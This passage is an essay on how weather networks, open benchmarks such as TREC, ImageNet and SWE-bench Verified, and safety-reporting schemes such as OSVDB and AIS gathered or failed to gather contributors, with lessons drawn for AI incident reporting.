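The monthly forms could help explain a storm only after it had passed. Henry had noticed that American storms generally move from west to east, so a telegraph message could travel ahead of one. By 1849 he had persuaded several telegraph companies to carry weather reports for free, as Glen Allen Weather's *Father of Weather Service* describes. Operators paused their normal traffic each morning to send a few words on local conditions. According to FOX Weather's *How the telegraph helped create one of America's first weather observation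 networks*, they reported the wind direction, whether the sky was clear or cloudy, and any rain or snow.

In the 1850s Henry put up a large map in the Smithsonian's lobby, where staff used coloured cards and arrows to show the morning's weather. Visitors could see it after ten o'clock, according to Bunk. Telegraph companies gave up a few minutes a day on their lines, and the map showed the public what those lines could do. But Henry depended on the companies' goodwill, and the telegraph reports stopped when the Civil War began and the army needed the lines.

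### FitzRoy's storm warnings

Britain set up a small weather department in 1854 to do its share of the work agreed at Brussels. Its head, Robert FitzRoy, lent tested instruments to captains who agreed to keep records. In October 1859 a storm wrecked the steamship *Royal Charter* off Wales and killed about 450 people. Google Arts & Culture's *Foundations of the Met Office* recounts how FitzRoy gathered observations from ports, observatories and private observers to show that the storm could have been tracked and its path predicted. In 1861 he began telegraphing warnings to ports, which hoisted signals for ships, and then publishing daily forecasts in newspapers.

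FitzRoy died in April 1865, and the government set up an inquiry. The Met Office, his department's successor, complains that many of the inquiry's members did not believe in his methods and that none came from his staff. The last public forecast appeared on 28 May 1866. The inquiry still proposed spending £3,000 of a £10,000 annual budget on telegraphy and storm signals. The Royal Society committee that took over the department accepted the money but suspended the signals on 7 December because, according to Hansard, FitzRoy's predictions had no scientific basis.

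The committee kept collecting observations and publishing a daily weather report. In June 1867 it offered to post the report free to any place, although a storm could easily arrive before the post did. By July, according to Hansard, it was willing to telegraph information about storms to places that paid half the cost, but it still refused to send "what have been called storm warnings", and a minister had to explain to Parliament why the two positions were consistent.

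Public demand brought the warnings back before the end of 1867, though forecasts did not return until April 1879. The scientists had asked whether FitzRoy's rules were sound, while ports and sailors, who had used the warnings for six years, wanted to know whether an imperfect warning was better than none. The network had lost the confidence of the people who controlled its budget, but its warnings had won it public supporters, which the Mannheim society lacked when its money ran out.

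### State services and common methods

Daily warnings were hard to run with volunteers alone because forecasters needed each morning's reading within hours, whereas a missed reading left only a small gap in a monthly table. In 1870 the US Congress assigned the telegraphing of observations and storm warnings to the army, whose Signal Service could order soldiers to take readings at the same moment. Henry handed over his volunteers in 1874, and a civilian Weather Bureau replaced the army service in 1891. Volunteers continued to record rainfall and temperature, for which a regular record mattered more than speed.

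Neighbouring countries' services needed one another's data, and they returned to the question that Maury had dropped. In 1873 many of their directors met in Vienna and created a permanent committee, which grew into the International Meteorological Organization. It was an association of directors, and its decisions did not bind governments. Its conferences and specialist commissions recommended common instruments, codes and definitions for each service to adopt.

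Albert Myer, the head of the American service, proposed at Vienna that every country take at least one observation a day at the same moment and exchange the results. Countries could keep their own methods for the rest of the day, so they could join without rebuilding what they had, as companies did when they added CVE names to their own catalogues of software flaws. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a body of governments, replaced the association in 1950.

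### What made weather data easier to gather

One advantage weather networks had over the registers of side effects and flying mistakes was that their observers had little reason to fear blame for what they reported. A doctor who reports a side effect may have prescribed the drug, but nobody is to blame for a fall in air pressure. FitzRoy's critics pointed out that forecasts can be wrong, but they criticized him rather than the people who read the barometers.

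Weather observers also send readings whether or not anything has gone wrong. About 20 stations observing three times a day could have given Hemmer almost 22,000 sets of readings in the first year, whereas a rare side effect may not produce a single report in hundreds of thousands of uses. Missing readings are also easier to find, because they leave empty rows in a weather table. A doctor who sends no yellow cards may have seen no side effects or may have ignored them all.

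Finally, a weather reading can immediately help the person who takes it, whereas a doctor gets no such benefit from reporting a side effect. A captain who sees the barometer drop can shorten sail before anyone else has the data.

### Paying for basic observations

These advantages do not cover the cost of a weather station in a poor country. WMO's members have agreed on the Global Basic Observing Network, a minimum set of observations for every country to make and share. Compliance is mandatory (Repnik, 2026, *Innovating ways to support developing countries*), but WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) reported in July that nearly 90% of the required observations were still missing across 77 of the least developed countries and small island states. The legal duty achieves little where a country cannot afford to comply, and much of the benefit of its observations goes to forecasters and their users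 elsewhere.

The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a United Nations fund, therefore pays for them. It gives grants to build or repair stations and then contributes to their running costs. WMO checks what share of the expected readings has reached the international system, and the fund bases the later payments on that share. This avoids Hemmer's difficulty with instruments that never produced any data. Paying for incident reports this way would be much harder, because nobody knows how many to expect.

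By April 2026, twelve funders had pledged $150 million and 61 countries were receiving support, according to SOFF (2026). The fund has also helped develop a set of global forecast data. *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (Snell, 2026) reports that this data is now free to every WMO member. A country can use the forecasts even if it doesn't share its own readings, whereas Maury withheld his charts from captains who sent nothing.

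Like the Mannheim society, the fund depends on a few sponsors. It is trying to raise another $200 million by the end of 2026 through a bond to help 30 countries meet the standard, IISD reported when the plan was announced. *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (Pardikar, 2026) reports that governments at the climate talks agreed on the need to maintain and expand monitoring, which gaps in American funding now threaten.

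## How did open benchmarks become shared standards?

A single research team can build an entire benchmark, whereas a weather network needs observers in many places. But a new benchmark lacks users. If one laboratory reports that its program recognises 70% of the photographs in a test, nobody can tell whether that is a good result until other laboratories have tested their programs on the same photographs.

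A benchmark can suddenly become widely used, as CVE names did, because a group can compare itself with others only by running the test on its own system. But a group that scores its own answers can also withhold a bad score.

### The common-task method

In the mid-1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began paying researchers to evaluate their systems on the same tests. Funding for AI had collapsed after an earlier boom. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that Charles Wayne restarted it by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. At IBM, Fred Jelinek was promoting a similar approach, the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how this approach spread through speech recognition and machine translation with DARPA's sponsorship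 and IBM's data.

Organisers gave every group the same task and training data. They then released test material but held back the answers. Each group ran its system and sent the output to a neutral scorer, often the standards agency NIST, which marked all entries the same way. The groups then met at a workshop to discuss what had worked.

In 1989 and 1990, officials planning Tipster, a government programme on searching and analysing text, copied this method from DARPA's speech research. *Evaluation Driven Research*, by one of those officials (Prange, 1996), says they thought the government needed to pay for the data, the evaluations and the full research costs of a core group of institutions, and to give others limited help to take part. They expected that once a task had attracted the leading researchers, many other institutions would take it up independently to keep pace. This resembles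 Rohlfs's idea of giving a telephone service free to a chosen group, except that the core group was paid to join.

Shared data and an agreed measure also helped researchers between formal evaluations. A group could change its program, see at once whether the score rose, and keep the change if it did. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes this "hill climbing" as a key benefit of DARPA's speech evaluations, and adds that well-defined tasks made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. According to Church and Hestness, papers on language processing rarely had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all had one a decade later.

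### How TREC's participants created its data

Researchers had tested search programs on shared collections since the 1960s, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon used 1,400 documents and 225 requests at Cranfield in England. By 1990 many had become dissatisfied, according to Voorhees (2007) in *TREC*. Even groups with the same collection used different measures and did not compare their results, and companies with far more documents doubted that the findings would apply to them. In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a large collection for its Tipster program. NIST also offered to run a workshop, which became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Ninety-two people from 25 groups attended the first one in November 1992 (NIST, 1993).

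A test collection consists of documents, a set of "topics" describing what a user wants to find, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. The documents were easy to copy, but the judgements required people. A typical TREC collection had up to a million documents and 50 topics, so judging everything would have taken 50 million decisions. A random sample would not have helped. If 200 of a million documents are relevant to a topic, a sample of 2,500 contains on average only

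2,500 × 200/1,000,000 = 0.5

of them.

NIST instead used a method called pooling. Each group's program ranked the documents for every topic, and NIST usually took the top 100 from each list. It merged these lists, removed duplicates and had its assessors judge only the documents that remained. With lists of 100, 25 groups would produce at most 2,500 documents to judge per topic, or 125,000 across 50 topics, and fewer when the programs found the same documents. NIST counted every unjudged document as irrelevant.

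Taking part therefore helped to create the dataset. Groups had to produce ranked lists anyway to get a score, and the assessors used those lists to decide which documents to check. Groups with unusual methods were especially useful because they could find relevant documents that the others had missed. They also benefited from joining, since the assessors would check their top-ranked documents rather than assume they were irrelevant.

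This could have made the collection unfair to anyone who used it later. Donna Harman of NIST and the computer scientist Justin Zobel checked and found relevant documents outside the pools. But according to a NIST summary, the omissions were spread roughly evenly across systems and did not harm those that had not taken part. Other researchers could then reuse the collection without paying for new judgements. The method worked less well as collections grew, because the same number of judgements covered a smaller share of the documents. *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reported biased judgements in a collection from the 2005 conference.

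By 2007 almost 300 groups from more than 20 countries had taken part in at least one TREC. Because the test changed each year, a higher score could mean an easier test. The SMART group at Cornell University therefore kept a copy of its program from each of the first eight conferences and ran every copy on every year's test. The later versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. This was only one group's program, but Voorhees, who managed NIST's retrieval group, says its results consistently tracked those of the other groups.

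### ImageNet's slow start

In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her student Jia Deng began building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of most things that English nouns describe. Most computer vision researchers were trying to improve their algorithms, but Li thought they needed far more data.

The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges words by meaning, so that a German shepherd is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) point out in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that WordNet had already combined synonyms and separated the different meanings of a word. An earlier collection, LabelMe, had let people choose their own names for objects, which created the kind of mismatched names that CVE was designed to remove from lists of software flaws.

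Search engines could supply the photographs, but many results showed the wrong thing, so people had to check them. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, reproduce their estimate for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each. If three people checked every image and each could check two a second, the work would take

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds,

or about 19 years without a break for one person. They tried hiring undergraduates, then considered letting algorithms choose the images. But a collection made that way would contain only what the algorithms of the day could already recognise. The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled images for the project.

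ImageNet was free and far larger than its rivals when it appeared in 2009, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, but it attracted little attention. The main computer vision conference gave the team a poster rather than a talk, and team members handed out ImageNet pens to promote the dataset. Some researchers asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one reliably.

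The team then turned part of the collection into a contest, in partnership with PASCAL VOC, a European competition that already had participants and a yearly workshop. The first ImageNet challenge, in 2010, had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images, compared with 20 categories and 19,737 images in that year's PASCAL contest. Contestants trained their programs on labelled images and sent predictions for unlabelled ones to a server. After the first year, the organisers kept the test answers secret even after each contest ended.

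A program could make five guesses for each image, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. Russakovsky and colleagues list the teams and their results.

| Year | Teams | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% |

The contest nearly failed in its second year, when only four teams took part. In 2012 three researchers from the University of Toronto entered a large neural network that had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. More teams entered in 2013 than in the previous three years combined, and most of them used neural networks. Li and Deng count 35 entries in 2010 and 172 in 2016.

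Free data, a respected partner and a yearly meeting had kept the contest going, but participation rose sharply only after a network from Toronto achieved a remarkable result. The organisers could not have planned that result, although they had made it more likely by providing the very large set of examples needed to fit the network's 60 million adjustable parameters. Researchers also discovered that a network trained on ImageNet could be adapted to other tasks, so the images were useful even to people who did not expect to win.

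### BIG-bench's outside authors

Unlike ImageNet, BIG-bench asked outsiders to write the test. It launched through a 2021 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, where participants submitted language-model tasks instead of research papers. According to ICLR's call for tasks, *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, teams at Google and OpenAI would run the tasks on their best-performing types of model. An academic who could not afford to train such a model could still see how it handled a question they chose.

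Contributing was also fairly easy. A task could be a single file of questions and expected answers, though reviewers checked each proposal against ten criteria. Contributors became authors of the resulting paper, and some presented their tasks at the workshop. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) reports that BIG-bench had 204 tasks on release, on subjects from computer code to social bias. A later count lists 450 authors, slightly more than two per task.

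BIG-bench's organisers hoped that open submissions would keep the test useful for longer. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that they worried about how quickly benchmarks became too easy. Models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, less than 18 months after its creation. BIG-bench was meant to be a "living benchmark" that kept accepting new tasks.

Many evaluators used only a small share of the tasks people contributed to BIG-Bench. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers selected 23 tasks, 11% of the total, to make BIG-Bench Hard. Each task had more than 100 examples and simple scoring, and no model had outperformed the average human rater on it. BIG-Bench Hard became one of six benchmarks on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

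*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a successor, calls both BIG-bench and its harder subset *de facto* standards for testing reasoning. It also reports that the latest models were scoring above 90% on the subset and that developers had stopped including it in their reports. Random guessing earned a fairly high score because 8 of the subset's 23 tasks offered only two answers. New submissions to BIG-bench could not keep the subset difficult, since its tasks had to stay the same for new scores to be comparable with old ones.

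### What leaderboards reward

A leaderboard, a public ranking of scores, gives developers a strong reason to submit results. A high position can bring publicity, customers and research papers, and developers have to share only a result, not an embarrassing record of harm. But they then want a high score for its own sake. Church and Hestness worry that research literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard", in which numbers matter more than explanations. Prange had warned that researchers would concentrate on whatever an evaluation measured, like a man who lost his watch across the road but looks for it under a street light because the light is better there.

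Developers can raise a system's score by tuning it to the particular test. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can fit their models to the formats and subjects that these visitors favor. Other benchmarks reduce this problem by keeping their answers secret, but teams can still tune to the test because each score the server returns shows them whether their last change helped.

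Developers can also submit selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance makes their scores vary around 1,200 with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten will on average be

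1,200 + 1.54 × 20 ≈ 1,231

although none of the versions is better than the others. In the paper's own simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 100 points means that people should prefer a model in 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. The researchers then entered several versions of their own in the real Arena and found that identical or nearly identical models could also gain from selective reporting. The same problem can arise when companies choose which AI safety test results to share.

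### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Test items can also leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of how well AI models fix software.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model had to change the project's code to pass hidden tests. Some of those tests rejected correct answers, so in 2024 OpenAI asked experienced developers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models soon reported their scores on this set whenever they released a new model.

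In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged others to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many of the tests were still faulty. OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

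The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had found hard. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, which is more than the 5–10% error rate the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement.

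Second, models had seen some of the answers. The projects' code and its later fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini repeated details of the bug report and the exact correction. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a feature that the project added in a later release.

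OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Its criticism is more credible because it had helped create the test and had used it to show its own progress. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It blocks internet access during the test and deletes the later history of each project so that models cannot look up the fix, but this cannot remove what a model learned in training.

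### Replacing worn-out tests

OpenAI recommended another set of programming problems, SWE-bench Pro, as an interim replacement. It found contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. For the longer term, it called for tests that specialists write in private, as they do for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Trained reviewers grade each GDPval answer as a whole, which costs more than automatic checks. Keeping questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

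A benchmark question becomes less useful once models have learned the answer or become so good that they all get it right. Popularity speeds this up, because more people copy and discuss the questions online and more developers work on them. A register of flaws such as CVE doesn't have this problem, because the name given to a flaw in 1999 still identifies it and becomes more useful as more people use it.

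ImageNet's test stopped being difficult even though the organisers kept the answers secret. A trained person misclassifies about 5% of the images, and by 2015 a neural network had done better. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records that the winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. They had tried to end part of the challenge in 2014, but companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having one shared measure.

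The ImageNet contest ran for seven years, whereas OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. If organisers fund only the initial benchmark, it may therefore stop being useful soon after it is widely adopted. TREC renewed its tests by having people judge new topics for each conference, but NIST and its sponsors had to fund those judgements every year.

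## Which safety-data projects failed to gather contributors, and what separates them from the successes?

CVE, the Yellow Card scheme and NASA's aviation reports are well known because they lasted, so a list of what they have in common can mislead. Suppose 100 groups start safety databases, 80 of them under a neutral body, and 10 succeed for reasons unrelated to who runs them. On average, 8 of the 10 successes will have a neutral host. Someone who studied only those 10 might conclude that neutrality explained their success, although 72 of the 90 failures had a neutral host too.

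Two studies that draw lessons for AI from other industries have this problem. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, used earlier articles to find nine American industries with "robust" reporting regimes, such as nuclear power and pesticides, then chose systems within them to compare. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, chose healthcare, transport and cybersecurity because they are high-risk sectors with established reporting frameworks. Neither method could identify an industry where reporting never took hold. But both studies describe weak systems within their chosen industries, including a railway scheme and a hospital programme discussed below.

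### A volunteer rival to CVE

In 2002, after Symantec had bought the company behind the Bugtraq database, a group of security researchers proposed the Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) because they wanted a source that no large company controlled. The database opened to the public in March 2004. Its organisers hoped that at least a thousand professionals would each give 15 minutes a week.

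*OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned* (Jericho, 2020) is an account of OSVDB by Brian Martin, one of its leaders, writing under the pseudonym Jericho. For five years, Martin and one colleague did over 95% of the work. Occasionally a volunteer signed up, then disappeared a week later. The data was free to everyone, whether or not they contributed. Some people emailed in new flaws, but they had usually announced them publicly too, so the editors would have found them anyway. Because the flaws were usually already public, contributors also had little need of legal protection, and the project offered none. It was short of people to check, describe and update entries, which MITRE paid analysts to do for CVE.

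The organisers tried several ways of paying for this work. Companies did not want to sponsor a database that needed improvement, and the organisers could not improve it without sponsors. From December 2007 they required companies to buy a licence before using the data in products, but many copied the website instead. One of these companies offered $20 when asked to pay. In 2011 the company Risk Based Security began to supply paid staff, and by November 2013 the database had over 100,000 entries, at least 20,000 more than CVE. Updates to the public site stopped in May 2015, and no one complained for months.

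OSVDB closed in April 2016. "The industry simply did not want to contribute and support such an effort," Martin wrote in a statement quoted by Security Affairs. HD Moore, one of the founders, puts more of the blame on the organisers. He told Network World, in *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down*, that the organisers had begun to treat the data as their own property, and that by about 2005 it was clear the project would not stay open. Martin recalls almost no outside help before the 2007 licence, so the licence cannot have caused the shortage. But if Moore is right about 2005, doubts about ownership could have put volunteers off within a year or so of the launch.

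OSVDB was larger than CVE and still never reached critical mass, because its size did not attract people to do the next week's work.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

In March 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that lets computers exchange signs of cyberattacks, such as malicious internet addresses. A 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing this information, but a stopgap measure keeps that protection in force only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

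The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has audited the service several times. The counts below come from two of its reports, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) and *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The totals count some indicators twice because the same indicator can go to both government and private members.

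| Year | Members | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | About 180,000 |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Most members only received data. In 2017, 2 of 188 members sent indicators, and in 2018, 9 of 252 did. The number of indicators shared therefore depended on a few large contributors. It fell by 92% in 2022, when a federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It rose almost tenfold in 2024 after one cybersecurity company joined and supplied 89% of the indicators in the feed open to all members.

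Members had to sign an agreement, but they received the same feed whether or not they sent any data, so they had no more incentive to contribute than readers of an open dataset. Sharing also took work. Some members' systems could not handle the file format, and others wanted training in how to send data back.

In the 2020 audit, 11 of 17 members said the feed's indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and only 5 called the service effective or helpful. The auditors thought the main cause was that few members sent data, which is the cold start problem again. The service also had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018. Its manager spent half her time on it in the first year and a fifth in the second. The Record reports that auditors later blamed the loss of members partly on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supply data.

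By 2025 the service cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 members.

### The national patient safety database

In 2000 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that lets hospitals send confidential reports to Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), which analyse them and advise on improvements. With limited exceptions, nobody can demand these reports in a lawsuit. PSOs can pass the reports to a national database, where a contractor removes identifying details.

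Hospitals did join PSOs. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), an audit by the health department's inspector general, recalls a finding from 2019 that over half of acute care hospitals worked with one and that nearly all of those found it valuable. (Dixon and Frase give a much bleaker picture by comparing 103 "registered providers" with 6,129 hospitals. The 103 appears to be a count of PSOs, since there were 108 of them in 2023, and one worked with 946 hospitals.)

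The national database fared far worse. Only 3 of the 44 PSOs that reported working with hospitals sent it data in 2022. It received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the auditors that it collects 500,000 a year.

A PSO has to convert its records into the government's standard format before sending them, and only 23 of the 44 used any version of that format. In return, the PSO gets an analysis of broad national trends, which is often too general to help a hospital prevent a particular kind of accident. PSOs receive no federal money for their work, and the agency in charge cannot require them to submit records.

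Hospitals also doubt the legal protection. Some fear that the health department will see their reports and punish them, because it runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme that pays for many of their patients. State inspectors acting for Medicare have asked hospitals for protected records, and state courts disagree about what the law covers. Patient advocates worry instead that some hospitals send reports to a PSO only to hide them from patients' families.

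### The railways' copy of the aviation system

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, began to copy NASA's aviation system. It hired NASA to receive and analyse the reports. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) found that, 15 years later, 23 of the country's nearly 800 railroads had joined. None of the largest freight railroads had, and about 77% of eligible employees worked for railroads outside the scheme.

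According to NASA, the scheme waives both the employer's discipline and the regulator's penalties for workers who report. It excludes most accidents, all injuries and any crime. But workers are protected from discipline only if their employer has signed an agreement with the regulator and the unions, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *FAQs*. Pilots, by contrast, can report to NASA without asking their airline.

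Railroads that stayed out told GAO that they already had similar internal systems and worried about confidentiality. Wei and Heim add that some members withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Outsiders had little chance to learn otherwise, because NASA and the regulator shared success stories only with members.

The large freight railroads later promised to join. Keppen notes in *When Will Class I's Fulfill Their C3RS Commitment?* that their trade association was still writing to the government about it in August 2023. Only BNSF and Norfolk Southern have begun limited trials, according to *Freight Railroads Don't Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds*, a summary of an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism.

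### Successes and failures compared

The table lists five successes first, then the four struggling projects. The last column measures each project's size differently, because no single measure fits both a list of flaws and a set of ships' logs.

| Project | Triggering event | Seed data | Private benefit | Cost of a report | Legal protection | Who paid | First useful result | Time to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
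| CVE | None | Draft of 663 flaws | Matched records, "compatible" label | Low, MITRE converted existing files | None | US government | Comparison of tools, 1999 | Under 3 years to 2,000 entries |
| Yellow Card | Thalidomide | None | Almost none | A few lines on a prepaid card | Promise of confidentiality and no discipline | UK government | Drug withdrawn, 1964 | 13 years to 8,000 reports a year |
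| NASA aviation reports | Crash of Flight 514 | None | Relief from penalties | One form, sometimes a phone call | Ban on use as evidence, waiver | Mostly FAA | 130 alerts in 3 months | 3 months to 1,464 reports |
| Maury's charts | None | Old naval logs | Free charts | Copying an existing log | None needed | US Navy | Faster route to Rio, 1848 | 4 years to 1,000 ships |
| TREC | None | Documents and topics | Comparable scores | Running one's own program | None needed | US government | Shared test of search programs, 1992 | 15 years to almost 300 groups |
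| OSVDB | Sale of Bugtraq's owner | Organisers' own entries | None | 15 minutes a week | None | Volunteers, donors, later one company | Entries cited by dozens of products | 9 years to 100,000 entries, few contributors |
| AIS | None | Government indicators | None | Software, formatting, staff time | Liability protection | US government | A feed that some members found helpful | 4 years to 304 members, then a fall to 88 |
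| National patient safety database | Estimate of 98,000 deaths a year | None known | Almost none | Converting records | Confidentiality, shield from lawsuits | Government for the database, PSOs for their own work | National trend charts | 3 to 13 contributing PSOs a year, 2010–2022 |
| Railway close calls | None | None known | Protection for workers, little for railroads | A form for the worker, an agreement for the railroad | Waiver of discipline and penalties | FRA | Better safety information for members | 15 years to 23 of nearly 800 railroads |

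Nine cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Seven factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and the table contains at most nine of them. The table can show that a factor is not sufficient, if a project had it and failed, or not necessary, if a project succeeded without it. Such a factor may still help, and the table cannot be used to estimate a new project's odds of success.

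Whether a project failed is also a matter of judgement, since OSVDB stayed open for 12 years and AIS was still running in 2025. Some survivorship bias remains, because these four projects left audits or memoirs and projects that collapsed before anyone noticed them did not.

### Seven possible explanations

A disaster does not reliably separate the successes from the failures. Thalidomide and the crash of Flight 514 persuaded governments to set up reporting systems, but the FAA's own programme, which began five months after that crash, received few reports. The estimate of 98,000 deaths a year did not fill the patient safety database either. CVE and TREC gathered contributors without a disaster.

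**Seed data.** Maury started with naval logs and made charts from them. Captains sent him their own logs because he could refuse the charts to anyone who sent nothing. AIS also started with plenty of data, because the government supplied indicators from its own classified sources and from commercial ones. But members could receive these indicators without contributing any, and almost none contributed.

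The evidence is mixed on whether a narrow first scope helps. CVE's founders limited each entry to a name and a description, while OSVDB's organisers wanted far more detail and could not complete entries to their own standard. That comparison seems to favour starting small. But AIS shared bare indicators, which often gave members too little information to act on, and the Yellow Card scheme did well with a very broad request for any suspected reaction to any drug. CVE's short entries were enough because its users already had the details elsewhere and lacked only a way to connect them.

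Pilots trusted NASA, as a neutral host, with reports they would not send to the FAA. The railways then hired NASA as well, but most railroads did not join, even though NASA's reputation was intact. Its neutrality could reassure workers who feared the regulator, but it gave employers no reason to sign up.

**Legal protection.** In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. The 2005 law gave hospitals that protection, but the national database still received data from only a handful of PSOs each year, partly because hospitals do not fully trust the law. Even a safe harbour that everyone trusted would remove only the legal risk. Sharing would still carry other burdens, and an organisation that gains nothing from it would have no reason to take them on. CVE had no special legal protection and did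 not need it, because the companies' records described flaws in other people's software.

Dixon and Frase compare two systems that collected reports from hospitals in New York State. A mandatory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system asked only about death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of mandatory reporting, but it is hard to explain a 63-fold gap by this narrower scope alone.

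Their second example is weaker. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes, and it then recorded 522 in under two years. The two figures are hard to compare because the first counts investigations and the second counts reports, and because more cars had these systems by then.

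A mandate does not guarantee participation. The White House told federal agencies to join AIS in January 2016, and the number of federal members rose to 52 in 2020 but fell to 18 by 2024. Companies can also exploit gaps in a reporting law. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted thefts of encrypted data, where companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

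**Steady public money** doesn't fully separate the successes from the failures. Governments have paid for CVE, the Yellow Card scheme and aviation reporting for decades, while OSVDB's organisers covered some of its bills themselves. But AIS had a much larger budget than OSVDB and still lost about two-thirds of its members in four years. In both AIS and the patient safety database, the money paid for a central service and left contributors to cover their own costs. Governments are also more likely to keep funding a project that works, so long funding is partly a result of success.

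### Who decides, and what they get

Private benefit explains more of the results in the table than any of these seven factors, if it goes to whoever decides whether to contribute. Captains who sent in logs got charts, and pilots who sent in reports got a receipt that could protect their licence. AIS members and OSVDB volunteers got nothing extra for contributing. On the railways, workers gain the protection, but their employer decides whether to offer it. In the patient safety programme, hospitals value the advice they get from their PSO, but the PSO gains almost nothing by passing on the hospitals' reports.

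The Yellow Card scheme is an exception to this pattern, since it grew even though doctors got almost nothing in return for reporting. But each report took little time, and the growth was slow and depended on repeated reminders.

A trial within a single scheme is better evidence than any comparison between schemes, because the host, the law and the form stay the same. The Swedish lottery-ticket trial came close to such a trial and suggests that even a very small private benefit can increase reporting.

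## What has been learned from collecting AI incidents from public sources?

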